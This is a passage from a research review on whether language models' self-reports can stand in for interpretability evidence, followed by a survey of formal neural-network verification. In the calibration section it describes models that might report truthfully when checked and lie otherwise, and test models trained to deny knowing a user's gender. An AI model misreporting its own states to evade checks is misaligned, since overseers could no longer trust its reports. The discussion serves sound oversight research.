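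Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false positives on ordinary trials. But they also frequently labelled the odd prompts as injections. That may have been the best available answer, since the only alternative was that nothing had happened, so the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text. The models still failed to distinguish this manipulation from injection. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result but failed the harder version.

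Singh and colleagues add that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation that is about another representation, which is close to Lindsey's fourth requirement. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. Its reports could be accurate and grounded, but the rule would not monitor anything as a state of its own.

This requirement matters less for replacing interpretability evidence than for a theory of mind. An auditor could make good use of the simple rule if it went off when, and only when, someone had tampered with the model. Confusing tampering with odd prompts is the more serious problem, because a report that means only "something is unusual" leaves the auditor to find out what.

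Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of usable answers. Qwen gave no false positives in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. Naming the concept was much harder, and Qwen named it correctly at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer.

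Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended towards concrete and pleasant things. These results suggest that the models lacked partial knowledge of the concept, because partial knowledge should lead to related mistakes, such as "cello" for "violin".

Lederman and Mahowald also placed the injected word in the model's earlier reply, for example replacing "Ok." with "Bread." This raised the rate at which the model named the concept correctly by up to 17.7 points, but raised the detection rate by at most 11.4 and caused no false positives. When they stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it named the concept correctly much less often. They conclude that models detect a disturbance by one mechanism and identify the concept by another, which works mainly because the injection makes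 the relevant word more likely. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

### Mixed replications

Even the detections need careful controls. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that in their setup an injection shifted answers to all yes-or-no questions towards yes, and that this shift entirely explained the apparent detections. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on open models, reports a similar effect on unrelated factual questions.

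Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias of that kind, but a good deal of bias on questions that resembled the one about injected thoughts. At one setting, Qwen said yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it could feel hands, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said yes as often when asked about another model's thoughts as when asked about its own. They base their case on the layers where it said yes about its own thoughts clearly more often than to any of these other questions.

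Researchers have also obtained conflicting results from the same model. The post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search across layers and injection strengths found no answer that met Lindsey's full standard, but Lederman and Mahowald found that the model detected close to a third of injections at some layers. Different standards may explain part of the gap. Lindsey requires a coherent answer in which the model detects the injection and then names the concept, while Lederman and Mahowald count detection separately and exclude incoherent answers from their rates.

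In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this work and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He focused on how often models deny having mental states because of what they have learned to say about being an AI, and on how much of the models' behaviour could be explained without introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for it without refuting it. The models most likely to introspect are the leading companies' own, and outsiders cannot examine their activations. He argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that they differ from open models, which show similar behaviour for less interesting reasons.

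### The components behind the answer

Tracing the computation that produces a report can show what the report depends on. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B and using transcoders. They found that detection works in two stages. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions. These features then suppress later ones, called gates, that by default push the model towards answering no.

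Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, opposite injections both triggered a detection in 23.3 percent of cases. This counts against the idea that some concepts merely happen to resemble the word "yes". If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, an injection one way along a line might trigger a detection, but the opposite injection should not.

The ability also depends on training. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 42 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, false positives disappeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But this kind of training also appears to reduce detection. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations the direction associated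 with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. This fits what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw in the last layers of Qwen, which suggested that the model has information its usual answer leaves out.

Macar and colleagues agree with Lederman and Mahowald on one point. They too found that the mechanisms that name the concept are in later layers and are largely separate from those that detect the disturbance. A detector that responds to disturbances in many directions also fits Singh and colleagues' claim that the models respond to anything unusual.

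In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a test to address these objections, described in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A general tendency to say yes cannot produce the right label. The researchers score only the first word of the answer, so the model cannot use its own output as a clue.

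Three small open models found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text at one of the positions instead of injecting the concept, the models rarely picked that position, so an odd word alone was not enough. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not work either. These controls are useful, but neither quite matches the instruction about an obsession that misled the models in Singh and colleagues' study.

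Zou and colleagues then intervened on the models' own attention heads, without a replacement network. They found a group of "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" that help select which position it reports. When they combined gate activity from an injection at one word with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position of the injection that supplied the router activity. Restoring the gate heads to their normal activity suppressed the report. The reports therefore depend causally on internal components with distinct roles. Zou and colleagues also argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive, because detecting an internal change is a form of introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words.

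The test still shows that the reports can be fragile. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in an earlier round. When nothing had been injected, the models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials on average, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 13 percent when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, question how much a model's ability to locate an injection shows about its self-knowledge. They disturbed one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and compared how well the model and a probe could identify it. Early in training, the probe identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model was still guessing. Probes did clearly better than chance even in networks with random weights. Earlier researchers had also recovered information from untrained networks. The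 disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that learns to report it need not have access to anything else about itself.

### How reliable the reports are

Lindsey's figures allow a rough estimate of how informative an answer from Claude Opus 4.1 is. Suppose that the chance of an injection is 50 percent, and that the model says yes to 20 percent of injections and never says yes without one. A no then lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 percent.

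A yes is much better evidence than a no, but its strength depends on how common tampering is. The model gave no false positives in 100 trials, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If someone had tampered with 10 conversations out of 1,000, the model would correctly flag about 2 of them and might wrongly flag as many as 30 others. An auditor could treat a yes as a reason to inspect the model's internals, but not as a substitute for that inspection.

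Probes have done better than self-reports where researchers have compared the two on the same trials. At the end of OLMo's initial training, under the settings most favourable to the model, Rubin and colleagues' probe identified the disturbed sentence 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. When they injected the disturbance at a slightly later layer, the model's accuracy was 37.7 percent. The probe had the advantage of being trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Self-reports could therefore be useful where there are no labelled examples to train a probe.

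Reports about injected concepts also cover only a small part of what interpretability researchers want to know. Lindsey says it is unclear how his results apply to natural conditions, and that the details models add, such as how intense a thought felt, may be invented. An injection is a large disturbance that does not occur in ordinary use, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested arises from the conversation itself and may cause no disturbance. The experiments also test whether a model can report that a state is present, and sometimes what it is about, but not whether it can report how it got from one step to the next. Claude got this kind of report wrong when it described how it had added 36 and 59.

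Self-reports are not yet reliable enough to replace empirical interpretability evidence, and they are least reliable when the model answers no. Developers train assistants in ways that discourage them from claiming inner states, and the results from Gemma and Qwen suggest that this training can hide information the network has. A model that answers no when asked whether it thinks it is being tested may not represent the test, or may represent it and have learned to answer no.

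## Can a self-report be checked without opening the model?

Opening a model means reading or changing its activations or weights, which takes a lot of work and is usually impossible for outsiders with the leading companies' models. If researchers could check self-reports from the outside, they might rely on them without doing any interpretability. They can sometimes check whether a report is accurate this way, but it is much harder to check whether the report is grounded.

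### What each check requires

Researchers can check a self-report if they can find out the reported fact another way. If a model predicts that it would answer a question with an even number, they can ask it the question. An explanation may not contain anything so definite to check, but researchers can test whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations written by unrelated models that had given the same answers. In every model family studied, other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations. Part of this advantage may come from the reasoning that some models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also showed the advantage.

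A self-report is grounded in an internal state only if that state helps cause it. *Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) formalizes this by requiring the report to vary with the state when an intervention changes the state but not the prompt.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a problem that affects most experiments on grounding. When researchers change something in a model and its report changes to match, the change may have reached the report without the model reading its new state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. For example, training a model on risky choices might make it risk-seeking and separately make it describe itself as risk-seeking. To rule this out, researchers need an intervention that could not plausibly produce the right report except through the state. When they wrote the post,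 Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that met this standard, Lindsey's concept injection, and after a reader's objection they added that even this experiment might not meet it.

### Stating preferences learned from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured accuracy by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each face one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, is always choosing between two condos, which differ in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always picks the option with the higher

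score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights and x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. (These weights describe preferences and are not the weights of the network.) The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the preference weights. Common sense was no help, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

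The researchers then had the models make new choices for each character and calculated which preference weights best explained them. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights. The stated weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same models without the training gave answers that barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01).

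So researchers can measure the accuracy of a fairly detailed self-report without looking inside the model. But Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training the models on the choices could, as a side effect, have disposed them to state matching weights, which would be causal bypassing.

### Comparing the causes of the choice and the report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models to look for a shared cause. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. As before, they trained only on choices, never on statements about preferences.

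Qwen3 32B started making good choices long before it started reporting its preferences accurately. At checkpoint 1,000, a version saved fairly early in training, the preferences behind the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only 0.25 with the model's reports. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the adapter's layers in sequence. The results suggest that the later checkpoint held its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model can verbalise a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words. An experiment on the 14B model fits this idea. The model's reports were inaccurate when they trained all 40 layers, but markedly more accurate when they trained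 only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not have this effect.

They then asked whether they could tell which models reported accurately without looking at the reports. For each new character, they trained one small adapter on top of checkpoint 1,000 and a matching one on top of checkpoint 3,000. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. Report accuracy was above 0.9 for that model and below 0.3 for the other.

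For each model, they turned the small adapter on gradually and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the resulting change in the output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting. If a and b are the two lists of contributions, then

attribution similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|).

The value is close to 1 if the same parts matter in the same way for both tasks, and close to 0 if the parts that matter are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

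This calculation uses the change in the model's output probabilities, but not the meaning of the numbers the model states. It would work just as well if the model gave its preferences in a code or an unknown language. It detects whether the choice and the report depend on the same weights, as they should if the report is grounded. Because the contributions are only estimates, the researchers also intervened by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. To recover a given share of the adapter's effect, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts.

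The setting is narrow. The preferences are five numbers in a simple sum, and the researchers could sort the models into accurate and inaccurate reporters because they already knew the right answers. The test also separates groups much better than individuals. The standard deviations of the scores were 0.26 for the accurate reporters and 0.10 for the inaccurate ones. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off at 0.18 would misclassify about 27 percent of the accurate reporters and 16 percent of the inaccurate ones.

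The accurate reporters also all came from one checkpoint and the inaccurate ones from another, so some of the difference in similarity might come from longer training rather than accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing 100 characters within checkpoint 1,000, where similarity was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.197, with a 95 percent interval from 0.006 to 0.375).

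Even if the test worked perfectly, it would not check grounding from the outside. It replaces reading the report with measuring the network.

### Training models to explain themselves

If untrained self-reports are unreliable, training might improve them. Such training needs examples of correct reports, so someone must already know the correct answers.

Plunkett and colleagues knew the correct preference weights because they had drawn them themselves. They trained the models to state the weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. The correlation between stated and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had instilled. For new characters facing new kinds of decisions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

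In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) checked a model's self-reports against its behaviour. They asked the model to suppose that it had received a given prompt and to name some property of its response, such as the second character or whether it was an even number. They then found the correct answer by giving the model that prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent after they trained it on 30,000 such examples. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

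Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to get many of the reference answers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe what a feature of a target model responds to, to predict what happens when researchers patch the target's activations, and to predict whether the target's answer changes when they remove a hint from the prompt. The explaining model is a separately trained copy of the target, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. Like Binder and colleagues, they compared it with a different model trained on the same task.

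| What the trained model had to predict | The target model or its copy | A different model |
|---|---|---|
| A property of Llama 70B's answer | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives in to hints or follow-up questions | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| The effect of patching Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| The effect of removing a hint from Qwen3 8B's prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

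Without training, Qwen3 8B got only 5.0 percent right on patching and 8.9 percent on removing hints. The advantage of explaining oneself appears in three of the four rows, but not on every question. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judge other models'. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations and not to require being the same model. When Li and colleagues had models describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, its predecessor Llama 3 8B did about as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B generally did worse.

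Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations that researchers feed into them. These answers may look like self-reports, but getting them requires opening the model to record its activations. The correct answers used in training came from the instructions in the original prompts, from existing labelled datasets, and from the text just before or after the point where the activations were recorded. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, but it often guesses wrong and gives an answer even when it has little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training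 and raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but their oracles still frequently invent details.

Other researchers create the states they want a model to report. Rubin and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hahami and colleagues that used introspection fine-tuning to make small models better at identifying which sentence researchers had disturbed internally. The researchers know the correct answer because they made the disturbance. Anthropic trained models to have known odd behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context, then trained a single adapter that gets such models to describe what they have learned.

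Training a model to report an internal signal accurately does not guarantee that its reports are based on that signal. Rubin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues, who found that models can give accurate reports by relying on other information that correlates with the signal. This was less common when the training included interventions, presumably because an intervention can change the signal without changing the information that usually accompanies it.

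### The circularity argument

When researchers trust a model's reports about its features because the reports match what interpretability tools found, every report depends on those tools. If the tools are consistently wrong about something, training the model on their findings will teach it the same mistake, and the agreement between the model and the tools will look like confirmation. On this argument, self-reports extend interpretability but cannot replace it.

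People who favour self-explanation largely accept this. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes situations researchers must always validate such reports with more rigorous techniques. Belinda Li, who led that study, argues in her essay *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) that models should explain themselves in ordinary conversation, so that people without special tools can question them. She adds that training and evaluating those explanations will still require tools for studying mechanisms.

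The argument does not apply to every method. Binder and colleagues checked self-reports without interpretability, and so did Li and colleagues, who removed a hint and ran the model again. Plunkett and colleagues used numbers they had drawn at random. But these checks mostly cover claims for which people needed interpretability least, because they concern either the model's outputs or something researchers had put into the model. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their task has no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can run the model on it. Behaviour often cannot settle what a model represents, or how it reaches an answer, when nobody planted the state in question.

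### Reports as calibrated instruments

The best reply is that scientists routinely rely on checks that other people have made. Someone who makes a thermometer tests it against melting ice and boiling water, and the people who use it don't need to repeat the test. Researchers could likewise test a model's reports on cases where they know the answer, measure how often the reports are wrong, and then rely on them in new cases. They would use interpretability to calibrate the reports, then get most of their evidence from the reports themselves.

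The training studies partly support this reply. Li and colleagues' explainer reached 71 percent of its final score on new features after training on only 0.8 percent of the labelled features, so training on a few labels can give much of the benefit of training on many. Its descriptions also predicted when a feature is active slightly better than the labels did, scoring 45.1 out of 100 compared with 43.3, apparently because training averages out random errors in the labels. Training would not remove errors that all the labels share.

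Bauer and colleagues give an example of calibration on the secret-word task, where a single answer from an oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only cases in which at least eight answers agreed, 19.4 percent of cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3 percent of those. An auditor could use such a figure to decide which answers to trust, provided that the new cases resemble the ones tested.

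Training a model to report on itself may not improve its answers to other kinds of questions. The models that Binder and colleagues trained could not predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues found an improvement that carried over to new preferences, but the models were still answering the same kind of question. Training a model to explain itself may also change how it behaves, which can make the answers it learned out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that models trained to explain a similar model's predictions often end up describing their own current behaviour better than that model's. This happens only if the explanations they learn from stay close enough to their own behaviour as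 training changes it.

Grounding affects how well a calibration holds in new situations. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees passes every test in a room kept at 20 degrees. Similarly, a model that has only learned to call itself cautious will be right until it meets a situation where it isn't cautious. Morris and Plunkett argue that grounded reports are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations because they change when the state changes. Researchers therefore have the most reason to check a report's grounding when they want to use it in cases very different from those they tested, and checking it usually requires opening the model.

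The reply also fails if a model has an incentive to misreport. Unlike a thermometer, a model might answer truthfully when it expects researchers to check and falsely when it doesn't. Researchers could then run any number of successful checks without learning how often it lies when it expects none. A model might also lie about only one subject and pass a calibration on every other. Some of the models on which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles had been trained to use a user's gender in their answers while denying that they knew it.

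Attribution similarity might not catch a lie either. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, none of the models had a reason to lie. A model that knew its preferences and stated the opposite could use the same weights to choose and to report, and so get a high score. To detect the lie, researchers would need separate evidence of the model's preferences, either from its choices or, if those don't reveal them, from its internals.

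## What can be proved about a trained network?

Unlike a self-report, a proof about a network does not depend on the model's honesty. The weights determine the output for every input, so in principle a long enough calculation could settle any exact question about the outputs. In practice, the length of that calculation limits what people can prove, and it can grow very quickly even for small networks.

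### A network with three neurons

Three neurons are enough to find the larger of two numbers, a and b. Each neuron computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Call this network A:

A(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

The last two terms always add up to b. If a is larger than b, the first term adds the difference and the output is a. Otherwise it adds nothing and the output is b.

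Suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, might begin by bounding each term separately. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0. The output is therefore at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

This limit is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The output could reach 2 only if b were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The method, called interval bound propagation, does not account for both terms containing the same b.

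A more careful verifier keeps a and b in the formula. On this range ReLU(b) is simply b and ReLU(−b) is 0, so only ReLU(a − b) causes trouble, because its input can be positive or negative. Verification researchers call such a neuron unstable. The verifier replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

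Here l = −1 and u = 1, which gives

A(a, b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

That is better but still doesn't prove the specification. The remaining error comes from the straight line, and the verifier can remove it by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the unstable neuron returns a − b and the formula reduces to a. If a is less than b, the neuron returns 0 and the formula reduces to b. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so the specification holds for all infinitely many inputs.

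Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a verification method sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Both bounding methods above are sound but incomplete. Adding case splits makes the second one complete, given unlimited time.

### Too many cases

Network A needed one split. A network with n unstable neurons may need up to 2ⁿ cases, because each neuron can be on or off. With 300 such neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

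*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that even simple questions about ReLU networks are NP-complete. A method that answered all of them quickly could also quickly solve a huge family of other hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether its variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied, and the corresponding network can produce a certain output only if they can.

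NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Reluplex, which takes advantage of this, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily fail to satisfy the ReLU function while the program repairs violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into cases only when it has to, and many neurons never need to be split.

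Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The 45 networks were built for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

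Most leading verifiers now combine straight-line bounds with case splitting. The best known, α,β-CROWN, starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unstable neuron with straight lines above and below it. This gives two linear formulas in the input variables, and the true output must lie between them. The slope of each lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and the verifier adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits an unstable neuron into its two cases and bounds the output again in each.

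The β refers to adjustable terms that *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added to the bounds to account for what each case assumes. Suppose a network contains both ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). In the case where a is larger than b, the second neuron must return 0. Earlier methods of this kind could not use that assumption when they bounded the second neuron, so they still allowed it to reach 1. They could also waste time on the impossible case in which both neurons are on. Graphics processors can calculate the new bounds for many cases at once, which made the method up to a thousand times faster than older ones that solved a separate linear program for each case.

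Verifiers still rely heavily on case splitting. The 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes straight-line bounds but never splits. It settled 92 of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, while three tools that do split settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the original work, some of these questions took days, and the runs on others never finished.

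### What verifiers could handle in 2026

A specification for a network consists of a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. The ACAS Xu specifications cover large regions of possible flight situations. The usual specification for images is much narrower. It requires that no small change to the pixels of one correctly classified picture alter the network's answer. Small changes can cause errors, as in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example, where turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green.

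In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call a specification local if it concerns only the neighbourhood of one example. Global specifications give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for images and text, because one pixel value or one number in a word's representation means little by itself. An aircraft's speed and distance have clear meanings, which helps explain why ACAS Xu has remained a standard test for almost a decade.

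The competition has been growing. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and in 2026 it compared 13 tools on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 main track, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

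These are some of α,β-CROWN's results. "Open" means that it gave neither a proof nor a counterexample in time.

| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: advice follows rules across a region of flight situations | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier: same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
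| Power grid: predicted settings come close enough to meeting physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers: small pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers: small pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier: pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

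The number of parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. Some of them let only a single pixel vary, which probably keeps most neurons either always on or always off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their specifications unresolved. They use the same basic architecture as large language models, which multiplies numbers computed from the input by one another. Such operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. The researchers who proposed the transformer specifications had also removed those that a simple method could prove.

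The sentence classifier shows that a proof about language may be far from a proof about a language model. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the verified network, with 128 hidden neurons, then classifies. For one set of sentences, the task is to detect whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To build a specification, the researchers generate paraphrases of a sentence, convert them into lists of numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

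Some networks are easier to verify because their developers trained them with verification in mind. One such network correctly classified 83.54 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For 66.04 percent of all test images, α,β-CROWN also proved that changing every pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range would not alter the answer. When a similar network had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.19 and 35.49 percent. Robustness and accuracy often conflict. Singh, Laurel and colleagues point out that a network that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust but nearly useless.

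Loose bounds get looser in deeper networks, because each layer's bounds are calculated from those of the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) saw this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* when they split a verifier's work between two graphics processors and used the interval method, which needs less computation, for part of the calculation. For the shallowest of three networks, the bounds matched the usual ones almost exactly. For the next they differed by up to 5.64, and for the deepest by up to 792. All these bounds were still correct, but bounds that wide would rarely prove anything useful.

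Memory is another obstacle. For one network with about 1.5 megabytes of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes during case splitting. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complained that verified models are not real models. They noted that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and put the competition's networks at a few hundred to a few million. VGG16 is larger than that, but still roughly a thousand times smaller than such a language model.

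For language models, researchers have therefore begun with individual parts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified components of small models, mainly GPT-2 from 2019 but also Llama 3.2 1B. At each layer, they considered a set of activations around those recorded for a sentence and its variations. They did not carry bounds forward from the prompt, because these would often have become too loose by the time they reached the layer.

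They propose joining such proofs into one about a whole model. Each block of layers would need a proof that its outputs stay inside the set of inputs for which the next block has been verified. The verified sets are still too small, by a factor of about five in one example from GPT-2. They suggest tighter bounds, larger sets or retraining parts of the model, but have not yet shown that any of these will be enough.

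### Rounded numbers and faulty verifiers

The proof about network A used real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and rounds halves up, and network A receives the inputs a = 0.15 and b = 0.035. The difference is 0.115, which the machine rounds to 0.12. Adding b gives 0.155, which it rounds to 0.16. This output exceeds the larger input, 0.15, which the theorem says cannot happen in exact arithmetic.

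Real computers keep many more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a large network performs a vast number of operations, and their order can change the result. The problem is worst near the boundary of a specification. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges might have to accept both answers.

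Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the specification exactly, as checked by the judges when they run the network on a fixed version of the software. If the input is valid but the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds numbers and a borderline case may come out differently on another system.

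Some verifiers allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to give limits that remain correct under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, argue that the software implementing a network must itself be proved correct, including its arithmetic. Companies also often store a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the function the network computes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to bound the resulting error using geometric shapes guaranteed to contain every possible output. A proof about the original network could then also hold for the compressed one if the proof's margin is larger than this bound.

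A verifier can also have bugs. The judges recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN, on a set of problems designed to test verifiers with hard-to-find counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 specifications of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs may be right, but a mistake would be hard to catch because the designers of the problems had removed the cases in which a standard search found a counterexample. ACT had 10 wrong or incomplete results elsewhere in the competition.

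A Lean proof can be checked without trusting the program that found it, but most network verifiers have to be trusted when they report that they have proved a property. The competition's organisers want to require tools to supply a checkable proof for every property they claim to have proved, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

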